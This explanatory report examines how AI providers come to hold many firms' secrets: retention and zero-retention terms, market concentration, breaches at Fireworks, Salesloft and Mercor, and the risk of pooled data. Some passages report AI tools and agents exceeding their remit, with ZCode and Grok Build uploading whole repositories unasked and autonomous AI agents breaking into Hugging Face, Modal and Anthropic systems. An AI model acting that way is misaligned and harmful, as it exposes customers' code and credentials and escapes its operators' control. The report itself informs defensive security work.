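# AI providers as concentrated holders of their customers' secrets

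## What companies hand to AI providers, and what the providers keep

An AI provider is a company that runs AI models on servers it owns or rents and sells access to them. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Businesses use these models to write software, draft contracts and search internal records. They send the provider prompts, files and the output of computer commands, and receive answers. Together, these inputs and answers are called customer content. Much of it is confidential. Because a handful of providers serve most of the market, each holds confidential material from many firms at once, including firms that compete with each other and some that compete with the provider.

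Companies have trusted outsiders with their files for decades, through hosted email and cloud storage. AI differs in two ways. A customer can encrypt a file before storing it, so that the storage company can't read it, but a model normally needs readable text to produce an answer. Many of the newer products are also agents, models that carry out a task over many steps and fetch material as they go, so employees no longer choose each item the company sends.

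### One bug fix

A developer at a payments company might ask a coding agent to find out why the refund test is failing and fix it. The agent consists of a program on the developer's laptop and a model on the provider's servers. The program sends the model the instruction and some context, such as a list of the project's files. The model replies with a request for an action, such as opening a particular file. The program opens the file and sends back its contents, and the model replies with another request. This may continue for dozens of rounds. The program usually resends the whole conversation each time, including everything the agent has read so far.

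By the end, the developer has typed only one sentence, but the provider has received every source file the agent opened. It also has the output of the test run, which may contain internal server names and, if somebody copied live data into the test database, real people's refund records. To find out why the test can't reach the database, the agent may have opened a configuration file, where developers tend to leave database passwords and access keys. If the company has connected its ticket tracker, the agent has read the bug report and the customer's complaint pasted into it. If the company has also connected mail and shared drives, the agent can search those for anything that mentions refunds.

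When an AI agent runs commands on a customer's machine, Anthropic receives the output, because the model can't act on it otherwise. Anthropic's guide for developers, *API and data retention*, is easy to misread on this point. It describes several agent tools as "client-side", meaning that the commands run on the customer's machine and the screenshots stay there, which is accurate about where the work happens.

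When a company connects an AI agent to outside systems, more parties receive its data. Agents often connect through MCP servers, programs that follow a common standard (the Model Context Protocol) for connecting models to tools. OpenAI treats these servers as third parties, and whatever the model sends to one falls under that party's retention policy.

### What a thief or a rival would want

Source code is the obvious target. A rival who obtains it gets years of engineering work, and an attacker can search it for weaknesses at leisure, without touching the company's systems or setting off an alarm. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, also keeps past versions in a directory alongside the current files. Stan (2026) points out in *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded* that this history holds old credentials, abandoned branches, internal hostnames and commit messages that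 nobody expected an outsider to read. Deleting a key from the latest version doesn't disable it, so a key in the history still works unless the company has revoked it.

Credentials (passwords, keys and tokens that let their holder into a system) are only a few dozen characters long, but their loss requires the most urgent response. A thief needs no expertise to use one, and the login looks normal in the victim's logs. A company can replace a leaked key in minutes, but only if it knows which key leaked. After a month of agents opening configuration files, few companies could say which keys were sent to the provider in which conversation.

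Internal documents vary more in how long they stay valuable. Quarterly results are very valuable just before publication but lose that value once they are public. Legal advice on a dispute, or the highest price a buyer will pay for a company, stays valuable for as long as the other side doesn't have it. Much of this material also belongs to clients, staff, or partners who signed a confidentiality agreement with the company and have never heard of its AI provider.

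The pattern of use also reveals things about a customer, even if nobody reads the content. A provider can see how many people at a firm use a model, which teams they belong to, and when the volume triples. Providers put this information under looser rules than content. OpenAI classes usage statistics, billing information and account details as "system data", which is not covered by its promise to store content in a region of the customer's choice. System data also includes the schemas for structured output, which list the fields into which a customer wants answers sorted. A schema with the fields "acquisition target" and "maximum offer" could suggest that a customer is considering an acquisition, even without the contents of those fields. Anthropic exempts the usage statistics of Claude Code, its coding agent, from its strictest privacy arrangement when a customer has turned on metrics logging.

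### Inside the provider

The request is encrypted in transit and decrypted on arrival. OpenAI uses Cloudflare, a network company, so that requests to its American and European regional addresses are decrypted inside the region. The first machine to receive the readable text may therefore belong to a subcontractor.

The provider's servers then split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and run the model on them. For each token, the model computes sets of numbers, called keys and values, that it uses when processing later tokens. The text and these numbers ordinarily sit in the processors' memory in usable form. Anyone with enough control of the machine at that moment could copy them, regardless of the contract's terms on storage.

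Agents resend the same conversation over and over, so providers save a good deal of computing through prompt caching, which keeps the keys and values the model has computed for use in the next round. OpenAI may hold them, encrypted, on the local storage of the machine that did the work for at most 24 hours. Anthropic holds them in memory and deletes them promptly when the cache expires. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* also sets a 24-hour limit, but on some models Google writes the cached data to disk by default when memory runs out. Customers can turn this off, but they cannot protect the disk copy with their own encryption keys. Because the cached data is derived from the prompt token by token, a cautious customer would count it as a copy, even though nobody can open and read it like a document.

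The answer goes back to the laptop, and other copies remain. Providers keep logs for misuse monitoring, which means checking customer content, by software or by people, for signs of attacks, fraud and other forbidden use. OpenAI's logs can include prompts, responses and the verdicts of its classifiers (programs that sort content into acceptable and suspect). Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and the misuse-monitoring rules of Google Cloud give the comparable periods. These are the defaults, for a business that has negotiated nothing:

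| What remains | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts and answers sent through the programming interface | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | No log for standard Gemini models; up to 30 days for the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models it resells |
| Content flagged as possible misuse | Longer than 30 days where the law or protection from harm requires it | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years | Up to 90 days |
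| Sessions of agents that run on the provider's servers | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them | 7 days for the Deep Research agent |

The Google column depends heavily on how the customer gets access. Large customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default from the 90-day log. When a developer uses the separate Gemini API, Google keeps all prompts, context and outputs for 55 days under its *Abuse monitoring*, and authorised employees may read what the filters flag. So two teams in one company could send the same question to a Gemini model, and Google could keep quite different records of it.

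Anthropic's two sets of terms don't fully match. In its developer guide, Anthropic says it does not retain conversation content by default, except for its newest and most capable models. In its business retention terms, it promises deletion within 30 days. Both can be true if 30 days is a maximum and most conversations are not kept that long, but customers should plan for the full 30 days.

Providers keep data from convenience features much longer than they keep logs. OpenAI's main interface for new applications, the Responses API, stores each response for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off. OpenAI keeps saved conversations, uploaded files, batch jobs and vector stores (search indexes built from a customer's documents) until the customer deletes them. Anthropic also keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date, and it keeps batch jobs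 for 29 days. Google's Interactions API, which handles conversations of several turns, stores them unless the developer turns storage off. This storage has a practical purpose, since an application can't search a file that the provider has deleted. But when deletion is left to the customer, somebody has to remember to do it, and the engineer who uploaded a file for a trial may have left the company a few months later.

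The longest fixed retention period for content itself applies to transcripts of Claude Code sessions on employees' own machines. Anthropic keeps these for six years by default, unless the organisation has set its own period or a no-storage arrangement applies. The transcripts feed into Anthropic's Compliance API, which lets a company's administrators audit how staff use Claude. A company may well want that record, and some regulators require one, but it also puts six years of source code and command output in one place.

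Deletion also takes time. Anthropic removes a deleted chat from the user's history immediately and from its storage within 30 days. OpenAI takes 30 days to clear objects that customers delete from its Assistants API. When a user clicks thumbs-down on one of Claude's answers, Anthropic treats it as feedback and keeps it with its associated data for five years.

### Zero data retention

Customers who want providers to keep less of their data can apply for zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider keeps no customer content after answering, subject to stated exceptions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible customers that the company retains neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. Anthropic promises not to store them "at rest" after returning the response. Neither company grants ZDR automatically. OpenAI has to approve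 the customer, and Anthropic enables ZDR separately for each organisation within a business.

The exceptions to ZDR matter because they cover some of the things agents do most. Features that work by storing something fall outside it, including uploaded files, hosted agents and Anthropic's code execution tool. Anthropic offers a separate arrangement for customers who handle health records under American privacy law, and under that arrangement its servers generally reject requests that use an ineligible feature. Under ZDR, the servers accept such requests, and the feature's normal retention period applies. A single engineer can therefore step outside the ZDR terms that the company's lawyers negotiated without seeing a warning.

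Suspected misuse is another exception. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report such material. Anthropic's exception is wider: it may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag a session, even for customers with ZDR. OpenAI may also withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models, with advance written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read that content. For its most capable models, Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for all customers unless it expressly authorises otherwise.

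Google Cloud customers who want zero data retention (ZDR) have to turn off storage in the Interactions API, leave request logging off, and avoid grounding answers in ordinary Google Search or Google Maps, which keep logs for three days and 30 days respectively and don't let customers turn them off. Google also uses the word "zero" loosely. For one specialised security model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), it keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days. It describes these logs as meeting ZDR standards for customers with master agreements, because they are stored in the customer's own cloud environment and Google has no right to have people review them. That arrangement may be perfectly good, but it still involves a 30-day log, so a customer who reads "ZDR" in a sales document should ask which meaning applies.

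Even the strict version of zero data retention (ZDR) is a promise only about the copies left after a request is processed. The provider's machines still handle the readable text while the model works, so ZDR reduces what an intruder can find in storage but does little against one who already has access when the request arrives.

### The same work on a personal account

The terms above apply to business accounts. Consumer accounts have different terms, and the difference is largest for training. Providers do not train on business customers' content unless those customers agree. On consumer accounts, the individual user chooses whether their data helps to improve the provider's models, as in OpenAI's *Security & privacy*.

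According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, if users allow training on their data, Anthropic may keep their chats and coding sessions in its training pipelines, in de-identified form, for up to five years. Users who later change the setting stop future use, but their data stays in models already trained and in training runs under way. De-identification normally removes whatever points to a person, so it does little to protect a company whose secret is an algorithm.

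These consumer terms also cover Claude Code when someone runs it from a personal Free, Pro or Max plan, which is how company material ends up under them. Suppose the developer from the payments company has used up the monthly allowance on the office account, or the office hasn't bought one. The developer signs in with a personal subscription and opens the same project. The agent works as before and sends the same files and keys to the same provider. But the terms depend on the account, so the employer's ZDR agreement doesn't apply. The employer can't view or delete the transcripts, and the developer keeps the account after changing jobs. It is hard to measure how often this happens because employers can't see these accounts.

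### How few companies receive all this

More than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, according to *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. The figure matches the index of Ramp, a company that handles business payments. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that the index measures the share of more than 85,000 American businesses in Ramp's data that made at least one AI payment in the month, which was 55.9 percent. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of the economy, but records of real payments are better evidence than executives' survey answers.

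Most of those customers buy from the same two companies. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reports Ramp's May figures as 41 percent for Anthropic and 39 percent for OpenAI, with OpenAI catching up over the summer. If these are shares of all the businesses in the index, they add up to far more than 55.9 percent, so many firms must pay both. A firm that uses two providers to avoid depending on one has put its material in two places.

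The most quoted figure is 88 percent, the share of business use of language models that the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures credited to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google combined. Menlo is not neutral, because it has invested in Anthropic over several funding rounds, as TechBriefly (2025) notes, and its numbers put Anthropic first. Its mid-2025 survey of 150 technical decision-makers gave Anthropic 32 percent, OpenAI 25 and Google 20, for a total of 77. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts business spending on deploying AI at $177 billion, more than four times the size of the market a year earlier.

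The venture firm a16z, another investor with stakes in the field, surveyed large companies and found that OpenAI received about 56 percent of spending and that 44 percent of companies used Anthropic in production. It also cites a panel of about 1,000 medium and large companies from the data firm Yipit, in which around 85 percent used OpenAI and nearly 55 percent used Anthropic. The investors disagree about which provider is ahead, and it would be unwise to rely on either for that, but they agree that two or three companies receive most of what businesses send to AI models.

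The big cloud companies belong in the count too, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google resell models that others make. Whether the cloud company or the model's maker handles the content depends on the exact product, a difference that buyers could easily miss. For Claude Platform on AWS and Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic is the data processor, the company that handles the data on the customer's behalf. Amazon is the processor for Claude on Amazon Bedrock, which is also an AWS product. Google Cloud sells one version of Claude that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages.

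When a company buys access to a model through a cloud provider, the model's maker may still be involved. For OpenAI's flagship models, Google Cloud by default logs prompts, files and responses for up to 30 days. A customer who wants zero data retention (ZDR) there must apply again, even with an existing approval from OpenAI, and OpenAI decides. Google's statements about where it stores the logs are also hard to reconcile. In its general monitoring rules, Google promises to store them in the customer's chosen region, but its terms for the OpenAI models specify storage in the United States. A European customer would want written clarification. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Google requires the customer to allow the retained data to be shared with Anthropic.

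That makes five companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Smaller providers and Chinese ones take the rest, and one of them provides the clearest recent example of how much a coding tool can collect.

### ZCode

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, makes a coding application named ZCode. In September 2026, a developer who writes as ferstar was clearing disk space and found that the application's folder had grown past 700MB. *Inside ZCode* (ferstar, 2026) traces most of the unexpected growth to one encrypted archive of 313MB. The archive held a snapshot of a commercial project he was working on, and a status file next to it recorded 564 failed attempts to upload the archive.

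He then reverse-engineered the application. ZCode requested permission to upload from Z.ai's server, packed the project into an archive, encrypted it, and sent it directly to storage that Z.ai rented from Alibaba's cloud. It encrypted the files with a one-off key, then encrypted that key with a public key from Z.ai's server. The private key needed to decrypt it stayed on the server, so neither ferstar nor ZCode could open the archive stored on his disk. He also found that the switches in the settings didn't stop the process.

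An inventory that ZCode had left unencrypted showed that the snapshot covered 42,411 files. Git data made up 86.6 percent of the snapshot by size and included the full history of changes, which isn't needed to fix a bug.

Z.ai apologised on 18 September and traced the uploads to an indexing feature that was on by default. The feature supported checkpoints, rollback to earlier versions and a "Repo Wiki" of explanatory pages that the server generated from the code. ferstar argues that checkpoints and rollback would need a key on the user's machine, and he takes the server-only key as proof that the purpose was to let Z.ai read the code. He is right about rollback, but a server has to read a project's code to write pages about it. The key arrangement therefore fits Z.ai's account of the wiki reasonably well, though it does not excuse sending the entire history without asking.

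How much data left users' machines is less clear than the headlines suggested. The 313MB archive was never uploaded, but Stan (2026), in *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history*, reports that one smaller snapshot of ferstar's did reach the server. It contained a public project of 538 files and compressed to about 15KB. Another blogger counted at least three uploaded files. Huxiu's *智谱ZCode"静默上传代码"风波升级，企业发函追责* (2026) describes a formal letter in which a business customer, Taiyuan Chengming Technology, accused ZCode of automatically uploading complete archives that may have included source code, database passwords, cloud credentials and employees' personal information. The letter said the uploads were still happening in the early hours of the day Z.ai apologised. These claims rest on forensic work by the company itself, which was five months old.

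Grok Build, the coding tool of Elon Musk's xAI, uploaded customers' whole projects before ZCode did. In July a researcher called Cereblab tested it by telling it to reply "OK" and open no files. CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026) reports that the tool still uploaded the whole project, including keys that had been deleted months earlier but remained in its history. Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026) describes a test on a 12GB project in which the model needed 192KB and the tool uploaded 5.10GiB, about 27,800 times as much. The rival tools in Cereblab's comparison, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, opened individual files and did not upload whole projects. Collecting everything was therefore a choice, since a coding agent can do its job without it. xAI stopped the uploads by changing a setting on its own servers, and customers had no say in that either.

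Z.ai's clean-up went further than most. It removed the Repo Wiki and the upload code in version 3.14.0 and published ZCode's source. ferstar confirmed that the upload code was gone but noted that the published source lacked its development history. *Z.ai's ZCode crisis exposes AI coding's enterprise trust gap* (Li, 2026) reports that Z.ai was also preparing a ZDR option for its model service. In outside checks of the storage, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology found no data, and the security firm NSFOCUS confirmed that the storage area and its contents had been deleted. But TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026) reports that the full audit reports and any record of who had opened or decrypted the files remained undisclosed. The checks are good evidence that the storage is empty now, but they don't show whether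 anyone copied the files in August.

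## Theft by outside attackers, and what pooling changes

A thief who wanted a company's source code used to have to break into that company or one of its contractors. AI providers now often hold another copy, along with material from thousands of other firms. The thief can choose the easiest target, and a break-in at the provider could yield far more than one company's files.

### The arithmetic of a pool

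Suppose 1,000 companies each have secrets worth $2 million, and each runs a 2 percent risk of losing them to thieves in any year. If the companies keep their secrets apart, thieves rob about 20 of them a year, for a total loss of about $40 million. If one provider holds all the secrets, worth $2 billion together, and runs the same 2 percent risk, the expected loss is again $40 million a year.

The average yearly loss is the same with or without pooling, but pooling concentrates the losses in rare years. Scattered losses stay fairly close to $40 million a year, and a $60 million year would be unusual. The pool loses nothing in 49 years out of 50, on average, and $2 billion in the other. Insurers can cover twenty claims of $2 million out of each year's premiums, but a single $2 billion claim could ruin a small insurer. A provider that could compensate one customer may not be able to compensate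 a thousand, and all thousand would need forensic investigators in the same week. Each customer's own risk is still 2 percent, though, so no customer has much reason to stay out of the pool for the sake of the others.

Pooling also gives attackers reason to spend more. An attacker with a 5 percent chance of emptying the $2 billion pool has an expected gain of $100 million, and could justify spending up to that much on the attempt. That would be enough to hire a large team for years, buy unpublished software flaws and bribe staff. The same chance against one company is worth $100,000, which might pay a skilled intruder for some months. The provider's risk is therefore unlikely to stay at 2 percent. If well-funded attackers raise it to 5 percent, the customers' expected loss rises from $40 million to $100 million a year.

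Real thieves would usually get less. A stolen secret rarely sells for what it is worth to its owner, and a thief who could recover only a tenth of the value would have a budget of $10 million. Break-ins also tend to reach only part of the stored data. If thieves took the secrets of 1 percent of the customers in the example, the loss would be $20 million. But a state actor (a government's intelligence service, or a group working for one) doesn't need to sell anything, and may value a single rival's designs more than any buyer would. The size of a haul also protects victims less than it used to, because a thief can have an AI model sort through a thousand companies' files.

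### How one theft leads to others

The example counts only the loss of the files themselves. Stolen credentials add to the harm because they open other systems. If one customer in ten had left a working key to another organisation's systems in its files, a thief who stole the whole pool would also have a way into up to 100 more organisations.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in October 2026, when Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models (models that anyone can download) for other firms, found that intruders had used its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) relays an account from Cursor, the maker of a popular coding tool. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area that held traces, the step-by-step records of its coding agents' work. The key gave the intruders access to the traces, which still contained credentials. Those credentials allowed a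 tampered version of a Claude Code extension to be placed in the cache of Cursor's extension marketplace. An extension runs on the machine of whoever installs it, so the theft at Fireworks endangered developers who may never have heard of the company.

Stolen keys can also stay dangerous for a long time. *Cloud Threat Highlights*, a report on the first half of 2026 by the Google-owned cloud-security company Wiz, describes criminal groups using credentials that other groups had stolen months before. In some of the attacks, an infected software package collected developers' credentials, which the attackers then used to infect the next package. A customer that sees nothing odd in the weeks after a breach may still have had its keys stolen.

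The theft of source code causes damage more slowly, though AI has made it much easier to search code for flaws. By March 2026, Anthropic had described its Opus models as able to find zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's maker, without human help (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). The owner can run the same kind of model over its own code and fix the flaws it finds. But the thief has a head start if the owner doesn't know about the theft, and a company can't replace its whole codebase the way it replaces a key.

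### Stolen accounts

The simplest way to reach a customer's content is to log in as that customer. A thief with an employee's password can read the employee's saved conversations. A thief with an API key, the credential that a company's programs use to call the model, can send requests at the company's expense and may be able to fetch files stored under the account, depending on the key's permissions. The damage at the provider is limited to one customer, so pooling many customers' data there adds little to it.

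Many of these thieves want the computing more than the documents. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes "LLMJacking", in which criminals steal access to a company's AI models and resell it. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and some victims had run up as much as $1 million before they cut off the thieves. Such a criminal doesn't value the pool at $2 billion, which counts against the arithmetic above. But the criminal may still take the customer's secrets along with the keys, and can pass them on to somebody who wants them.

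Attackers can steal accounts more easily if they know whom to trick. In November 2025 an attacker copied data from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used on its website for developers. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and the identifiers of organisations. It contained no prompts, answers, passwords or keys, but it gave the attacker a list of people who probably had access to their employers' OpenAI accounts. OpenAI warned them to expect convincing fake messages. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on the 25th, so the attacker had 16 days to use the list before OpenAI knew who was on it.

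### Connected applications

When a company connects an application to its mail or sales records, the system that holds those records usually issues a token that lets the application in without a password. The application's maker then stores the tokens for all its customers together. These tokens give access to the customers' documents, even though the maker may store hardly any of the documents itself.

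Attackers stole from such a pool in August 2025. Salesloft, a sales-software company, owned Drift, an AI chat tool for company websites. Many customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept sales and support records. The attackers stole the tokens Drift used to access those accounts and copied records out of Salesforce. Google's investigators estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The tokens were valid, so the attackers didn't need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce. They also searched the stolen records for cloud keys and passwords that customers had pasted into support tickets. Cloudflare found 104 of its own tokens in the stolen records.

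The theft exposed customers' business records, not prompts to an AI model. But an AI agent with access to a company's mail, shared drives and ticket tracker needs the same kind of tokens, and whoever stores them for many companies runs the same risk as Salesloft did.

Customers also give keys to their AI suppliers. Cursor's key to its traces was one example, and Uber had a similar arrangement. By Uber's account, as David reports it, the attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's license data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. Uber's alerts never fired. A supplier's login is expected there, so an alert for unfamiliar logins would have missed it.

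### Suppliers

AI providers depend on suppliers too, including volunteers who maintain free software. In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free library that connects applications to AI services. The code was built to collect credentials. Smalley reports in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* that the project suspected someone had taken over a user's account on PyPI, the public index developers install Python packages from. The project removed the code within hours, but developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day.

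One victim was Mercor, a startup that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It described itself as one of thousands of affected companies. An extortion gang named Lapsus$ then claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The gang published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal tickets and videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Nobody has confirmed the total, and an extortion gang has reason to exaggerate it.

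The breach at Mercor may have exposed AI companies' training methods and contractors' personal data, but it did not involve what businesses had typed into Claude or ChatGPT. In this case the AI companies were the customers, and several rivals had confidential projects at the same supplier. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated.

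Two months later an infected library reached OpenAI itself. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes malware on two employees' devices, which took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data. It had been installing controls that would have blocked the infected package, but the two devices hadn't received them yet. The repositories also held the certificates that prove an application comes from OpenAI. An attacker could have used them to pass off malware as a ChatGPT app, so OpenAI replaced the certificates and required Mac users to update.

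In October 2026 a startup called Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems. The agents got in through third-party business software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). They reached personal data of staff and customers but not conversations with Claude, according to *ИИ-агенты стороннего стартапа взломали Anthropic* (Монахова). Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access that day (AiSeek, *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours*, 2026). Twelve hours is alarmingly quick, but the agents got into the sales, personnel and IT systems, not those that hold customer content.

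State actors also attack through suppliers. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes an attempt by Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, to use an AI attack tool called ARTEX to compromise software companies and reach others through them.

### Software flaws

A flaw in widely used software can expose many companies even when they don't store their data in one place. In 2023 the Cl0p gang exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer tool, and broke into hundreds of organisations at about the same time. The thefts affected nearly 100 million people, as Nolan recounts, and the extortion went on for months. Many of the victims ran MOVEit on their own servers, but keeping their data apart didn't help them much because every server had the same flaw. The scattered version of the example, with its 20 separate thefts, assumes that companies' defences fail independently,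 which makes scattering look safer than it is.

In 2023 Storm-0558, another Chinese group, used a single stolen key to read the email of many Microsoft customers. Microsoft's servers used the key to authenticate logins to personal accounts, but a flaw made them accept it for business accounts as well, so the group could forge logins to both. It read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department. The State Department noticed before Microsoft did, although few companies have more security staff than Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and still didn't know how the group had got the key.

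AI hosts have a weakness of their own because they run models and code that customers supply. An attacker can sign up as an ordinary customer and look for a way into other customers' environments. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes a year of tests in which researchers tried this at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and at Replicate and SAP AI Core. The researchers, who intended to report the flaws they found, gained access to confidential data and models on these platforms, so customers' material was accessible to an outsider.

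AI models now carry out some of these intrusions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in that July by an autonomous AI agent, which reached internal datasets and several service credentials. When it published the notice, Hugging Face was still working out whether the intruder had touched customers' data. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) identifies the intruder as OpenAI's models, which had also got into a customer's account at Modal, a cloud platform. Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in September, researchers in a bug-hunting programme used Claude to break into OpenAI's ChatGPT systems. The researchers were invited to test the systems and are not known to have stolen customer content. But if AI makes attempts easier, providers should expect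 many more of them.

### Doors left open

Customer data can be exposed without anyone breaking in. In January 2025 researchers at Wiz looked at the internet addresses of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, and within minutes found a database that anyone could open and copy without a password. It held more than a million log entries, with users' chats and API keys in plain text. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz reported it. The chats were in operational logs, which engineers keep to check whether a service is working and tend to guard less carefully than the main database.

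Anthropic also had two accidental leaks in March 2026. It first left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of its Mythos model. Days later, it published the source code of Claude Code, around 500,000 lines, by including the original files in a public release. Anthropic blamed human error for the source-code leak and said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The first leak became known for revealing Anthropic's plans rather than any customer's material. Nolan notes that an early version of Claude Code had leaked its code in a similar way in February 2025.

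Leaked keys are more common than leaked databases. Wiz's *Exposure Report* examined private companies on the Forbes AI 50 list, excluding the few with no presence on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. It found that 65 percent had leaked at least one verified credential. Wiz searched the companies' official pages, employees' personal repositories and deleted copies of projects. One company with no public repositories and 14 members on GitHub had still leaked a credential.

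The 65 percent figure doesn't show that anyone used a leaked key to steal data, and it comes from Wiz, which sells products that find such keys. The list covers only private AI companies, so it leaves out Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and it includes firms that never run a model for anyone else. The most serious examples involved the companies' own assets, including a token that opened about 1,000 private models, and none involved customers' prompts. It may be more worrying that almost half of Wiz's warnings either never reached the company or got no reply, since that can leave a working key in public.

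### The Fireworks thefts

The Fireworks intrusions come closest to the danger the arithmetic describes, because Fireworks ran models for more than 10,000 customers and thieves took some of those customers' data. On 6 October 2026 the company discovered the first of two intrusions, in which someone had used its internal credentials to reach keys stored for a small number of customers. In the second, attackers attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines on 23 October, and used it to get into those machines the next day. According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), they reached billing records and, for a few customers, also keys, parts of datasets and unfinished model weights.

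Fireworks and its customer Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, give accounts that are hard to reconcile. Fireworks said that its model service kept no customer data by default and that it had no evidence of leaked prompts or answers. But Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that the stolen data included transcripts of chats with Notion's AI. *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Notion as saying that Fireworks had promised by contract to keep nothing, but had kept data anyway. Notion had used Fireworks to sort chats into categories for a feature called Insights. Fireworks may have counted that material as a stored dataset rather than as prompts, which would make both statements technically true but would make no difference to the people whose chats were stolen.

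The damage was limited. Notion counted fewer than 1 percent of its workspaces as affected, and the transcripts did not include what the AI had fetched with its tools. Most were not labeled with their author or company, although a chat about a named product could reveal its author's employer. Notion advised affected customers to replace any password or key they had pasted into a chat. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that exposed third-party API keys then led to further security measures.

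Fireworks first told Notion on 2 November that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Four days later, Fireworks said the intruders might have reached customers' data too, and Notion wrote to its customers on 9 November. If the intruders took the chats during the intrusion of 24 October, they had 16 days to try any keys in them before the keys' owners heard.

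Fireworks was not alone. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine such platforms that disclosed incidents in October, with three more added by 3 November. The list includes Warp, whose breach exposed the logs of AI agents. Most of these companies are far smaller than OpenAI or Google, but they run code, hold keys and keep logs for many customers.

### How much better a provider must be

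The usual defence of pooling is that a large provider guards data better than its customers would, which is probably true for many of them. A firm of 50 people may have nobody who works on security full-time, and running its own AI software would give it another system to defend. Wiz put decoy copies of LiteLLM and similar programs online, and its *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that attackers targeted them throughout the 90 days, with tools adapted to each program's internals.

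How much better the provider has to be depends on how many more attacks it draws. In the example, suppose that each company faces one serious attempt a year, with a 2 percent chance of success. If a provider faces *n* independent attempts, each with a chance *q*, its yearly risk is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To keep that at 2 percent, it has to hold *q* down to these levels:

| Serious attempts a year | Highest tolerable chance per attempt | Improvement over one company |
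|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | None |
| 10 | 0.2% | About 10 times |
| 50 | 0.04% | About 50 times |
| 1,000 | 0.002% | About 990 times |

In the last row, every thief who would have attacked one of the companies attacks the provider instead. This is somewhat too strict, because attackers who all try a route the provider has blocked will all fail. But the table also treats all attempts as equally good, and an attacker with $100 million will make better ones than an attacker with $100,000. To make the pool no more tempting than a single company, the provider would have to make a 5 percent chance of success cost attackers 1,000 times as much as it would at that company. RAND, a research organisation, grades AI labs' defences by security level, and an attacker with a budget of around $100 million belongs towards the top of its scale.

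A more basic problem with the argument is that a company that sends source code to an AI provider keeps the original, so the provider's risk of theft is added to its own. Email is different, because a company that moves it to a cloud host can switch off its old server, and a safer host then makes the company safer. If the company and the AI provider each have a 2 percent risk, the chance of a theft from at least one of them is almost 4 percent. A provider ten times as safe lowers that to about 2.2 percent, and no provider can lower it below 2. Better security at the provider is therefore a good reason to prefer it to running a model in-house with weak defences, but not a reason to think that sending the code makes it safer.

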